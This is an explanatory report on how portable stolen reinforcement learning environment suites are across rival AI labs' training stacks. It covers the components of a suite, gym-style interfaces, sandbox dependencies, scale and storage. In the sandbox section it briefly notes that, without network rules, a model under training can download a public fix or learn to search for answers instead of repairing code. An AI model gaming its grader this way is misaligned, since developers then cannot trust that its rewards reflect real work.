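# How portable stolen reinforcement learning environments are across training stacks

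## What an environment suite contains and what it means to port one

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text across a huge corpus. An environment suite is a collection of what developers need for this training, namely problems for the model to work on, a place where it can work on them, and code that scores the result.

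Suites have become expensive. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs, and most of those who gave a price put a single task at $200 to $2,000.

An environment suite consists of files that a thief can copy, but the copy is valuable to a rival developer only to the extent that it works in the rival's own training system. Pretraining code is a natural comparison because it is also valuable and made of files. Is a stolen suite easier to port than stolen pretraining code?

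Companies already sell environments to several labs at once, which suggests that environments can be ported. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* relays reports that Chinese labs buy exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI, and a product with several customers has to run in several training systems. But vendors build for resale, whereas a lab's in-house suite has only ever had one user, so its engineers had little reason to keep it separate from the software around it. *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025), a newcomer's walkthrough on Hugging Face, says that environments often depend on one particular training stack, which makes them hard to adapt or share.

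### The training loop in one bug fix

In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse reported a small bug in Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. Django's username check should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols, but it accepted names that ended in a newline. The check used a text-matching pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final newline. Replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text, fixes the bug.

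A report like this is easy to turn into a training task. In *Agent-RLVR* (2025), a method for training models to repair software, such a task consists of the issue text, a snapshot of the repository, a Docker container (an isolated package of operating system, libraries and code) and a set of unit tests. Here Grosse's report is the prompt, and the container holds Django as it stood before the fix.

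The model only produces text. The harness, a program around the model, extracts a command from that text, runs it in the container and returns the output. The model might search for `UsernameValidator`, open the file that defines it, change the pattern and run a few tests. The record of these steps is called a rollout, which ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on turns or time.

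Then the grader runs the tests. Some failed before the fix and should now pass, such as a test that Django rejects a username with a trailing newline. Others passed before and must still pass. *SWE-Master* (2026), a training recipe for coding agents, gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a model that fixed the pattern but broke something else in the login code would get 0.

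One scored rollout gives the trainer little to go on, so the usual methods have the model attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, a framework for training coding agents, write the comparison as

Â_i = (r_i − r̄) / (std(r) + δ)

where r_i is the reward of attempt i, r̄ is the average reward in the group, std(r) is the standard deviation, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model tries the Django bug eight times and succeeds twice. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets roughly +1.73 and each failure roughly −0.58. The trainer raises the probability of the tokens that the model wrote in the two successful rollouts and lowers it for the other six. The updated model then produces the next batch.

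Labs run this loop at a scale that needs dedicated infrastructure. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, where a typical container job creates thousands of sandboxes and one unit of about 160 machines serves around three million sandboxes a day.

### Which parts belong to the suite

A thief who takes "the environments" gets the components in the upper rows of this table and possibly some of those in the middle rows. The rival must supply its own versions of the components in the lower rows.

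| Part | In the Django task | Usual side |
|---|---|---|
| Task data | The bug report and the version of Django to start from | Suite |
| Container image | Linux, Python and the unrepaired code | Suite |
| Grader | The tests and the script that turns their results into 0 or 1 | Suite, except for judge models |
| Tools | A shell and a file editor | Suite or harness; sometimes a hosted service |
| Harness | The program that sets the prompt, runs commands and enforces limits | Varies |
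| Configuration | Turn, time and memory limits; network permissions | Both |
| Sandbox platform | Starts, isolates and stops the containers | Training stack |
| Inference server | Runs the model to produce tokens | Training stack |
| Trainer | Updates the weights | Training stack |
| Scheduler | Decides which rollouts run where, and when | Training stack |

Some open projects clearly separate the environment from the training stack. Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks, keeps each task in one folder with an instruction, a configuration file, a recipe for the container, a reference solution and a test script that writes the reward to a fixed location. Harbor's *Overview* claims that these tasks don't depend on the Harbor framework, though any system that runs them must still support the format. For the training stack, *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for building agents,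 lists a trainer, an inference service, a sandbox runtime and a driver that passes messages between the model and its sandbox.

The harness causes most of the trouble in porting because systems put it in different places. Du and colleagues treat it as part of the environment, as does NVIDIA's documentation page *Environments*, which places the model outside. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts a public hub of environments, packages tasks and harnesses separately. Other systems run the agent's turn-by-turn loop inside the trainer. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes this as typical of earlier work and moves the loop into a separate service that the trainer reaches over the network. A thief who copied only the task folders from a lab that runs the loop inside its trainer would not get the loop.

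How common the older type still is matters a good deal for portability, but there is little evidence on it. Lee (2026) argues in *The Training Grounds* that production training has converged on a split design, with the trainer, inference server and environment as separate processes, and that this makes environments shareable. But only two of the seven systems he classifies use the split design. Two others keep the model and environment together in one training loop, and three put the model behind a remote interface. None of the seven is a leading American lab's internal system.

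Configuration is also split between the environment suite and the platform that runs it, though less obviously. In the sample request that Huang and colleagues print, the caller names a container image in a registry, caps the memory at 4 GB, and allows access to Python's package index while blocking JavaScript's. Anyone could copy those few lines of text, but the registry and the machinery that enforces the network rules belong to DeepSeek's platform. The platform also assembles many sandboxes from a base image, a task-specific workspace and a layer of tools, rather than from a single image. In one week its containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, and a workspace has no operating system without its base image.

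The meanings of "environment" and "task" also vary. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, defines an environment by its possible states, the actions available and the rule that takes one state to the next; a task then adds a goal and a reward. Barber and Denain describe an older convention in which the environment includes the reward and a task is only a starting state. Prime Intellect uses "environment" for the control flow among agents working on a task. Some practitioners use the word for one container with one task, and others use it for a whole collection. A report that a lab had lost a thousand environments could therefore refer to a thousand bug-fixing tasks, or to a thousand simulated applications with hundreds of tasks each.

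### Four kinds of task

The simplest tasks require a single answer that a short program can check. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents one such set, in which the model reads a broken configuration and log excerpts from a training job and returns a structured diagnosis. The grader recomputes the correct values and gives partial credit without using a judge model. Such tasks need little more than a programming language to run.

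Repository tasks like the Django bug need a working container. The old library versions must still install or already be in the image, and the tests must behave as they did when the task was written. Coding suites often have a separate container for each task because, as Barber and Denain note, setting up a repository takes relatively few resources.

With clones of websites and business software, by contrast, the costly part is building the application, and one imitation of Excel or Airbnb may support hundreds of tasks. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* put the price at about $20,000 per website and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. A clone also needs a way to start every attempt from a fresh state. According to *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a framework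 for training models to use tools, if two rollouts write to the same database, their changes collide, and the grader, which reads the final state, gives both the wrong reward. A working copy therefore includes the application, its data and whatever resets them.

Some tasks depend on services outside their own files. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, sends the model's tool calls either to sandboxes or to hosted services, and takes its reward from either a rule-based program or a judge, a second language model that scores the attempt. If the hosted service or the judge is internal to a lab, a stolen task contains a call to something the thief does not have. A rival can substitute its own search engine or judge, but the task may then run and produce different scores. Some of the clones also fall into this group. ChinaTalk's example is an imitation of PowerPoint that comes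 with a grading rubric written by consultants and designers. Where a judge model applies the rubric, a copy of the application and the rubric still lacks the judge.

### Three tests for a ported task

A task moved to a new training stack can "work" in three senses. It can run, meaning that the sandbox starts, the tools respond and the grader returns a number. It can grade as the original did, giving the same attempt the same reward. Or the rival's model can learn from it.

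A ported task can easily run without being graded the same way as the original. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ported more than 80 public benchmarks to Harbor's format and checked them with parity experiments, running the same agent and model with the same settings on the original and the port. Their reviewers still found four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark in which the port never triggers the simulated events that the grader waits for, so every attempt times out whatever the agent does. The project had already filtered its pool for tasks that strong models fail, which tends to select broken ports, so the four cases can't be used to estimate how often ports break. They do show that a port can get past careful reviewers who have the original for comparison and still be useless.

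A task can also grade exactly as before and still not train the model. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the formula above gives zero for all of them, and the model does not change. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is about 94% at a 30% success rate but about 15% at 2%, where roughly six groups in seven would waste their computation. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The original developer tuned the difficulty of its tasks to its own model. According to ChinaTalk, the value of the environments vendors sell also depends partly on difficulty calibrated to a particular model.

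A ported task can fail the grading test and still train the model, because adding the same constant to every reward in a group, or doubling them all, barely changes Â. A substitute judge that is uniformly harsher than the original would therefore train the model in much the same direction. A judge that ranks the attempts differently would not, and a grader that sometimes times out for reasons unrelated to the model's work adds noise. A rival does not need the port to grade like the original, but comparing scores is still useful because a mismatch is often the first visible sign that something in the port is broken.

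Anyone judging a particular suite can check its parts in roughly the order they would come up during a port. The first is the interface, often a small set of gym-style calls, through which a trainer communicates with an environment. Next are the sandboxes and the registries, package mirrors and network rules they depend on, followed by the connection to the rival's inference server and trainer, which require an exact record of the tokens the model produced. A task that passes these checks will run, and the remaining questions are how difficult it is for the rival's model and harness and whether its grader still gives the same rewards. It is worth comparing the environments with pretraining code, or making an estimate for a whole suite, only after answering those questions. The breach at the data vendor Mercor is relevant to that estimate.

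## Checking whether the interface fits: gym-style APIs and open environment libraries

A trainer and an environment can work together only if they exchange messages in the same form. The trainer has to be able to start a new attempt at a task, send the model's actions, and find the reward. If the rival's trainer makes different calls from the ones a stolen suite is written for, nothing runs until someone writes an adapter. Such adapters are usually short, but how many a rival needs, and what else it has to rebuild, depends on how the lab packaged its environments.

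Many current libraries base their calls on those of OpenAI Gym, a 2016 toolkit that gave reinforcement learning researchers one interface to a shared set of test environments. Its successor, Gymnasium, kept the two main calls, `reset()` and `step()`, but its maintainers at the Farama Foundation changed `step()` in version 0.26.

### The calls, one at a time

OpenEnv, an open-source library that Meta and Hugging Face launched in 2025, uses three calls: `reset()`, `step()` and `state()`. In simplified form, a trainer would run one attempt at the Django task like this:

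```
obs = env.reset(split="train", index=412)   # fresh container, unrepaired Django
history = [obs]                             # obs contains the bug report
while not obs.done:
    action = model.act(history)             # e.g. search for "UsernameValidator"
    obs = env.step(action, timeout_s=60)    # run the command, return its output
    history += [action, obs]
reward = obs.reward                         # 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0
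info = env.state()                          # attempt ID and number of steps
```

`reset()` starts an attempt. According to Hugging Face's *Core API*, it accepts a random seed and an ID for the attempt, and in environments with many tasks the trainer also passes a task number and a split, such as training or test. For the Django task, the environment would prepare a container with the unrepaired code and return the bug report as the first observation.

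`step()` sends one action to the environment, with an optional time limit. The server checks that the action matches the format the environment's author defined, executes it, and returns an observation with two standard fields, `reward` and `done`. While the model is searching through files, `reward` can stay empty and `done` is false. When the model submits its fix, the environment runs the tests, fills in `reward` and sets `done` to true.

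`state()` returns bookkeeping that is separate from what the model sees, such as the attempt's ID and the number of steps so far.

An adapter between two gym-style libraries mostly renames and regroups values. In GEM, a research library for language-model agents, `step()` returns five values, including one flag for an attempt that reached its end and another for an attempt that hit a limit. To use a GEM environment with a trainer written for OpenEnv, an engineer would set `done` to true when either flag is true. Converting in the opposite direction loses a little information, because `done` is true both when the model finishes and when it runs out of turns.

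Each environment's author decides what the messages in the calls contain. One environment may expect a shell command as its action, while another may expect a tool name and a list of arguments. An OpenEnv server publishes a description of its formats, so a rival would not have to guess them. An in-house environment may have no such description, but an engineer can work out the formats from the code.

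### The same environment in six libraries

Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026) built the same environment in six open libraries for *The ultimate guide to RL environments* to see how much the choice of library mattered. All six could express the environment. They differed mostly in how they connect it to the rest of training, and some of these differences are harder to bridge than others.

Differences in naming are the easiest to reconcile. The score comes from a "rubric" in OpenEnv and verifiers, a `verify()` call in NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, and a field on every tool response in General Reasoning's Open Reward Standard specification. Differences in reward timing are harder to handle. The Open Reward Standard attaches a reward to each tool response, whereas NeMo Gym scores the whole attempt after it ends. A trainer that needs one number per attempt can add up the per-step rewards, but a trainer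 whose method relies on per-step rewards gets much less from a suite that scores only the end.

Portability also depends on where the environment runs. Three of the six libraries run it as a separate web server, and the other three run it inside the trainer's own process. Inside the trainer's process, the environment's software has to coexist with the trainer's, and Kolavi and colleagues warn that a library that requires a conflicting version of a common package such as PyTorch can break training. A rival with a different trainer is likely to run into such conflicts. If the environment runs as a server, its dependencies stay separate from the trainer's.

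The team also had Anthropic's Claude write a Wordle environment for all six libraries in a single session. The in-process versions took minutes, while the server versions needed further rounds to get the container and deployment files right. Wordle is a tiny game with no database or old software to install, so this is weak evidence of how hard it would be to move a real suite. But most of the added difficulty of a real suite lies outside the interface, and the result suggests that AI coding tools can do much of the work of translating the interface itself.

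A suite is less convenient when it is built around a complete coding agent, such as Claude Code, that runs in the sandbox and manages its own conversation with the model. The trainer no longer controls the loop and depends on the agent to return a record it can train on, including exact tokens, which a later section covers. Kolavi and colleagues say developers have to repeat this integration work for each harness.

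The interface also has to work at training scale. With 64 prompts and eight attempts at each, a trainer needs 512 environments at once. By default, OpenEnv allows only one session per environment, and its server won't start with more unless the author has declared that sessions don't interfere with one another. A rival could instead run many copies of such an environment. The web server is rarely the limit. In a benchmark reported by Kolavi and colleagues, eight processor cores handled 2,048 simultaneous sessions. Two machines handled only 128 before the testers corrected the load balancer's settings, and 16,384 afterward.

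### How the open libraries package an environment

An OpenEnv environment is a web server in a Docker container. The trainer reaches it over HTTP or WebSocket, which keeps one connection open for the whole attempt. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation describes the design as "container-first", meaning the environment's libraries and operating system are packaged with it.

Brown's *verifiers* (2025), a library that Prime Intellect now maintains, packages an environment as installable Python code. Earlier versions contained the whole multi-turn loop, and supporting new kinds of agent then required one extension after another, as Brown explained in a talk, *Modern Post-Training* (2026). A redesign in July 2026 split the environment into a taskset, a harness and a runtime, where the harness executes. Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1* gives the example of a taskset of 100 addition problems with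 an exact-match reward, written in a few dozen lines. A developer can give the same taskset to a bare model or a full coding agent, and the library makes basic checks that the harness supports what the taskset requires.

The harness can stay unmodified because verifiers puts a server between it and the model. The harness sends requests in one of three common formats (two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic), and the server passes them to the trainer's inference server. According to Prime Intellect's page for the package, the trainer controls the model, the sampling settings and the number of rollouts. A stolen taskset therefore doesn't need to include any of these.

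NeMo Gym runs as a group of servers beside the trainer. The quick start in NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym* launches three: one for the model, one for the agent, and one that holds the task's resources and checks the answers. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem* page lists three trainers that can use NeMo Gym, two of which NVIDIA did not write.

Harbor's task folders are simpler still, since nothing in them corresponds to `reset()` or `step()`. The program that runs a task builds the container, lets an agent work there and then runs the tests. By contrast, *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Python library whose environments the training script calls directly. The library comes with example scripts for five trainers.

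| Library | What an environment is | Environments it can load | Maturity its developers claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEnv | A web server in a container | Its own; designed to work with verifiers, Harbor and others | "Experimental", according to Hugging Face |
| verifiers | A Python package | Harbor in full; NeMo Gym and OpenEnv at alpha stage | New version a preview, according to Prime Intellect; package classed as beta |
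| NeMo Gym | Servers beside the trainer | Aviary, Harbor, OpenEnv, Reasoning Gym, verifiers | "Early development", but used in production training, according to NVIDIA |
| Harbor | A folder of files | More than 80 public benchmarks, through adapters | Worked with 22 agents by May 2026, according to Shi and colleagues |
| GEM | A Python object in the trainer's process | Its own; also Reasoning Gym and TextArena games | Research release with results on 24 environments, according to Liu and colleagues |

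Harbor has the widest support in the table, probably because a folder of files depends least on the program that runs it. Prime Intellect's example loads Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, into verifiers with two short class definitions that name the dataset, and the scoring is included automatically. A suite already in Harbor's format would therefore need almost no interface work in a training stack that supports verifiers or NeMo Gym.

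### Why a shared format saves work

Without a common format, developers who want to run m benchmarks with n agents have to write an integration for every pair, or m × n in total. With one, each benchmark needs a single adapter into the format and each agent a single connection to it, which makes m + n. Shi and colleagues give this as the reason for building Harbor's adapters. For 80 suites and 22 harnesses the difference is

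80 × 22 = 1,760 integrations against 80 + 22 = 102.

The saving is smaller for a single rival, which needs to support only its own harness and trainer, not the other 21. With n = 1, 80 differently built suites need 80 adapters with or without a standard. The rival's work depends on m, the number of different interfaces in the stolen material, which can be far smaller than the number of tasks. If a lab keeps 10,000 tasks behind one internal interface, the rival has to write one adapter. If each of the lab's teams built environments in its own way, the rival may have to write dozens. An internal standard that saves the lab's engineers time therefore also makes the suite easier to port.

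Some adapters are much harder than others, so counting them understates the work. Shi and colleagues had each adapter reviewed in three stages, by a bot, a junior reviewer and a senior reviewer, and the project drew over 10,000 GitHub comments, very roughly 125 per adapter. Much of that effort went into checking that scores had not shifted, which goes beyond getting the calls to match.

A port by Prime Intellect gives a better idea of the effort for a mixed suite. In July 2026 the company put 23 public collections, with about 365,000 coding, terminal and search tasks, behind one taskset interface. According to Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, each collection had its own harness, container conventions and grading scripts. SWE-bench, a set of real GitHub issues, applies its tests through a generated script. R2E-Gym, a similar collection, builds them into the container image, and the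 search benchmarks each have their own judge. The engineers kept each collection's scoring code and standardised everything around it. For one collection they copied about 3,600 lines of upstream code that reads test logs from different programming languages.

Brown said in his 2026 talk that the whole company had fewer than 40 people, so a port on this scale doesn't need a large lab. But the company had advantages that a thief would lack, because the collections were public, came with papers and documentation, and were meant for other people to use. Many tasks were also unusable once connected. After checking that the reference solution passed the tests and that doing nothing failed them, Prime Intellect kept 17,202 of 20,181 tasks in the Scale-SWE collection and 2,232 of 4,703 in Multi-SWE. The interface didn't cause these losses. The company attributes such failures to broken images, flaky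 tests and tasks that a model could pass without editing anything, which the checks on sandboxes and graders would find.

### What the standards leave out

A suite can comply with an open standard and still lack most of what determines whether training works. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), OpenEnv standardises how developers publish, deploy and call environments but leaves reward definitions and training loops to other libraries. In June 2026, support for task collections, rewards defined elsewhere and automatic checks of environment quality was still only planned.

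The reward field in an OpenEnv observation is optional, so an environment can follow the standard and never return a score. If a lab computes rewards in its training code, a rival that copies only the environments gets a suite that starts, accepts actions and returns output, but the rival can't train on it until it writes new graders. The first thing to check about the interface is therefore whether the suite's own code produces the reward.

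The standards are also still changing. In *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025), Hugging Face presented the first OpenEnv specification, which gave `step()`, `reset()` and `close()` as the calls for building an environment. By June 2026 the main calls listed were `reset()`, `step()` and `state()`. Hugging Face warns users to expect bugs and API changes, and NVIDIA gives a similar warning for NeMo Gym. Prime Intellect released version 0.2.0 of verifiers on 10 July 2026 and 0.3.0 four weeks later. It has stopped maintaining the old design and had to port all its internal environments to the new one.

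This instability is less of a problem for a rival with a stolen suite than for the suite's maintainers. The rival can keep using the version of a public library that the suite was written for, as Prime Intellect recommends for old verifiers environments once version 1.0 arrives. If the suite depends on a lab's private library, the rival can do this only if that library was stolen too.

### What vendor sales show

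The market offers some evidence about portability between the large labs, whose training stacks are private. Barber and Denain found that vendors often deliver environments as Docker containers, but environments on Prime Intellect's hub use a lighter Python package, and most mathematics problems need no environment because the model uses no tools. Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

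A vendor that sells the same product to several labs can't rewrite it from scratch for each one and keep the non-exclusive price that low. If vendors charge more for exclusivity mainly to replace lost sales, the price gap suggests they expect a typical non-exclusive product to find roughly four or five buyers. Labs may also pay extra to keep a product away from competitors, in which case vendors expect fewer buyers.

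Prime Intellect described the market differently when it launched its *Environments Hub* (2025), complaining that startups were building environments to sell exclusively to a handful of large closed labs. The two accounts are compatible if "exclusively" means that only those labs can buy, not that each product goes to just one of them. Prime Intellect was also promoting an open alternative, so it had a reason to stress how closed the market was. I would give more weight to the founders' prices, although two founders are a small sample.

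A sale is also weak evidence that an environment fits the buyer's reinforcement learning stack. Vendors often don't know what customers do with their environments, and one founder said it would be hard to tell whether buyers were running reinforcement learning on them or collecting good solutions for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples. Supervised fine-tuning needs far less from the interface, because one successful rollout is enough and the trainer never calls the environment. Another founder said that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning, since large reinforcement learning pipelines are hard to build. Those labs are the most likely users of a stolen suite, and they could get some value from it even if it never ran inside their reinforcement learning system.

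### In-house suites

Labs' own environments don't have to follow any of these formats, and they make up a growing share of the total. A founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Building environments in-house saves labs the vendor's margin, keeps their training priorities confidential and lets them use their own expertise in fields such as AI research. Rivals have the most reason to want these environments because they can't buy them.

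Little is public about how labs build their reinforcement learning environments. The published figures are about scale. Kolavi and colleagues cite 20,000 parallel environments for Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and hundreds of thousands of environments for M2.5, a model from the Chinese lab MiniMax. OpenEnv's governing committee includes NVIDIA, Microsoft and the environment vendors Mercor and Fleet AI, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. NVIDIA is the main exception to the secrecy. It publishes NeMo Gym and claims to have used it in production training of its Nemotron models.

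A lab with hundreds of thousands of environments can't connect them to a trainer one at a time, so it almost certainly has one or a few common internal interfaces, which keeps the number of adapters low. But those interfaces may still depend on the lab's other software, and an environment that imports a private library for its tools, logging or scoring will fail if that library is missing.

Someone with access to the lab's code can usually tell which of these cases applies:

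| How the lab built its environments | Likely interface work for a rival |
|---|---|
| Harbor folders, or packages for a public library | Very little, because public loaders exist |
| Separate services with the lab's own calls | One adapter for each distinct set of calls |
| Python classes that the trainer imports | Adapters, the private libraries they depend on, and possible version conflicts |
| Task files only, with the loop or the reward code inside the trainer | Rebuilding the missing loop or graders |

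## Checking what the sandboxes depend on

An adapter lets a rival call `reset()`, but the call won't produce a working sandbox if the sandbox depends on servers the rival doesn't have. The Django task is a good place to start because it depends on very little.

### What one task needs in order to start

The Django container starts from an image, which is a stack of file layers. The lowest layers hold Linux, the next hold a particular version of Python, and the upper ones hold the libraries and the unrepaired Django code. An engineer builds the image once from a text recipe and stores it in a registry, a server that provides images by name. For each attempt, the sandbox platform fetches the image and starts a container from it.

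| What a task needs | In the Django task | Where it usually sits | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base image | Linux and an old Python version | Inside the finished image; otherwise just a name in the recipe | The build fails |
| Image registry | The server holding the finished image | Owner's systems | The container never starts |
| Package mirror | A source for libraries and test tools | Owner's systems; needed for building, or when the model installs something | The build fails, or newer versions break the tests |
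| Secrets | None; other tasks may need a key for a search service | Owner's key store | Tool calls return login errors |
| Network rules | A block on reaching Django's repaired code | Platform configuration | The task runs, but the model can look up the fix |
| Mock services | None; other tasks may need a fake mail server or shop | Extra images, or a shared internal server | Timeouts, or a task that no model can solve |
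| CPU and memory limits | A few cores and a few gigabytes | A few lines of text | Slow or crashing tests |
| Snapshot | None; other tasks may need a saved virtual machine or a filled database | Platform storage | The attempt starts from an empty or wrong state |

A stolen task may include the container image itself or only the image's name. A name alone, as in DeepSeek's sample request, is useless to anyone who can't reach the registry, while a copy of the image's layers includes the operating system, libraries and code. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes self-contained task images, which Beam's developers keep in a registry that follows the common industry standard. Ordinary container software can open such images anywhere.

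A rival that has only the recipe must rebuild the image, and the recipe may refer to the owner's package mirror. For example, Willison (2026) found in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* that OpenAI blocks general internet access from ChatGPT's container but lets the standard Python and JavaScript installers fetch packages through internal proxies. OpenAI's training sandboxes may differ from this product container, but a lab with similar rules in training would have recipes that point to its own proxies. The rival could get public packages from a public registry instead, but would have no public substitute for packages the lab wrote for itself.

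Rebuilding can also produce a container that starts but doesn't work properly. If the recipe doesn't fix the version of each library, the installer fetches the latest one, and a test written years ago may fail whatever the model does. LEGO-RL, by Du and colleagues, guards against this by fixing versions and putting everything the tests need into the task image, so that a result doesn't depend on what an outside server returns that day. This was meant to keep rewards trustworthy, but it also makes the tasks easier to move.

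Missing network rules are harder to notice because they make the task easier. The repair to Django's username check is public, and a model with open internet access could download it. The repository's own history can also contain the fix. LEGO-RL hides the history while the agent works and restores it if the tests need it. If a lab's platform does the hiding, a copied image still contains the history, and the rival's model may learn to search for answers instead of repairing code.

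Some settings also reflect the speed of the owner's hardware. DeepSeek's sample request sets the container to stop after 300 seconds without activity. A rival with a complete copy would still lose the container partway through an attempt if its inference server took more than five minutes to return the next command.

When a sandbox fails partway through an attempt, the trainer may score the attempt as wrong. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts at the Django bug succeeded, and each earned about +1.73. If a timeout turned one of those successes into a 0, that attempt would get about −0.38, and the trainer would make a correct fix less likely. Du and colleagues make the setup stop at the first error, which separates broken environments from failed attempts. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Prime Intellect trained on public environments, leaving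 out any attempt at a coding problem if the sandbox failed. Without a check like these, a rival could train for days on a faulty port before anyone noticed.

### Tasks that need more than a container

Containers on one machine share its operating system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. This makes them lightweight, but a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel may be able to affect the whole machine. Platforms therefore offer stronger kinds of isolation, and a task written for one kind may not run in another.

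DeepSeek's platform has four kinds of sandbox. Short stateless jobs, such as checking a programming exercise, run in containers that are kept ready. Repository tasks like the Django bug each get their own container. Security and computer-use tasks usually run in small virtual machines, which have their own kernel but use more memory and start more slowly. Android and other work that needs a complete operating system or graphics runs in full virtual machines. Huang and colleagues deliberately left the choice to the caller, so each task's configuration has to name the right kind. A rival that runs only containers could run the first two groups of tasks immediately but would need to add virtual machines for the others.

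Beam's developers first isolated every sandbox with gVisor, a program that sits between the container and the kernel and imitates the kernel's functions. As they added more complex tasks, including ones that start several containers together, a growing share needed features that gVisor doesn't fully support, and some showed subtle bugs. The container images were complete, and the problems came from gVisor. Prime Intellect also used gVisor for INTELLECT-3, whose tasks were mostly simpler, and didn't report any such problems.

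Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, point out that computer-use tasks need actions to take effect quickly, or the model spends much of the attempt waiting. In long tasks, virtual machines and browser connections also have to stay up for hours. Most environments run on CPU-only machines, so a rival needs a second fleet in addition to the one that runs the model.

### Starting thousands of sandboxes at once

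A laptop can easily run one Django container, but reinforcement learning needs thousands running at once, and methods that work for ten sandboxes can fail at that scale.

Senghaas and colleagues first used Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for managing containers across many machines, and sent every command through its central control server. With thousands of sandboxes, the server's database became the bottleneck, and each command took up to 2.5 seconds when the code itself should have taken milliseconds. An agent in their software tasks may take 200 turns, so at one command per turn an attempt could spend more than eight minutes waiting. They then built a gateway that sends commands directly to the sandboxes, and had each sandbox report when it was ready. After these changes, start-up took less than 10 seconds regardless of load.

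Downloading images caused a separate problem. Public registries limit how fast one customer can pull images, and the traffic can fill a machine's network connection and delay start-up by minutes. According to *INTELLECT-3*, Prime Intellect keeps a private registry that streams images, so a container can start once the files it needs first have arrived, and keeps sandboxes for common images running in advance. DeepSeek loads images on demand from a file system that all its machines share. When its engineers instead downloaded whole images before starting, a test workload took 1.7 times as long.

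These problems arise on any large platform, so the solutions belong to the training stack and a copied suite normally arrives without them. Several developers have already built their own:

| Developer | Published scale |
|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | Over 4,000 sandboxes at once for coding problems, with a target of 256 per machine |
| Moonshot, maker of the Kimi models | More than 10,000 instances at once, according to SemiAnalysis |
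| Alibaba, for Qwen3-Coder | 20,000 parallel environments, as cited by Kolavi and colleagues |
| Amazon | 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, across 122 training runs |
| DeepSeek | About 380,000 at once in one unit; up to 32,000 requested by a single job |

The figures measure different things and come from the developers or from analysts, so they can't be used to rank the platforms. They do show that the capacity for a large suite exists outside the leading American labs.

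By DeepSeek's numbers, a good platform also saves a lot of hardware. One unit has about 250 terabytes of memory and 30,000 processor cores, or roughly one core for every 13 sandboxes at peak. Sandboxes can share cores because each sits idle while the model writes its next command. If each reserved the four cores allowed in the sample request, the unit would need about 1.5 million cores, fifty times as many as it has. Many sandboxes probably have lower limits than the sample, but a rival that couldn't share cores this way would still have to buy far more machines or run fewer attempts at a time.

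A rival without a platform can start with open-source software. *Sandman* (2026) describes the sandbox service that Amazon built for its own training runs and compares it with three open-source systems. When clients requested 10,000 sandboxes at once, Amazon's system delivered them in 308 seconds and a tuned version of an open system called agent-sandbox took 547. Amazon's engineers did the tuning, and a less experienced team might get worse results. Even so, a rival could tolerate waiting nine minutes instead of five. The gap was wider for running an empty command, which took 2 milliseconds on Sandman, 14 on agent-sandbox and 204 on OpenSandbox, another open system. Over 200 commands, OpenSandbox would add about 40 seconds, much less than a large model usually needs to write 200 responses.

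### How much storage a suite takes

Container images make up most of the size of a coding suite. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which proposes a way to train coding agents without containers, reports that the images for SWE-bench Verified take 605 GB, or about 1.2 GB for each of its 500 tasks. The images for SWE-smith take only 295 GB, although it has tens of thousands of tasks. Its developers install a repository once and then plant many bugs in it, so many tasks can share an image.

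According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At 1.2 GB each, their images would take up roughly 30 terabytes. Sharing more data between tasks would cut this a lot. SWE-MiniSandbox stores the project files and a cache of dependencies instead of whole images, and uses 89 GB for SWE-bench Verified, or 15% of the space the images take. It also prepares a task in 24 seconds on average, compared with 89 seconds with containers. DeepSeek's whole platform holds petabytes of images and layers, but these cover many workloads and probably many old versions.

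The bug reports, tests and recipes are tiny compared with the images, so a theft could include every task description and none of the images. How much this hinders the rival depends on where the code came from. For public repositories, it can rebuild most images automatically. SemiAnalysis describes how SWE-rebench, an open collection, does this at scale. A language model reads a repository's files and writes out the Python version, installation commands and test commands. The pipeline then uses the known fix to check that each task's tests work. It began with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, though filters on quality and size caused some of the drop. A rival with a stolen suite would start from tasks that had already passed a similar check, so it should lose fewer.

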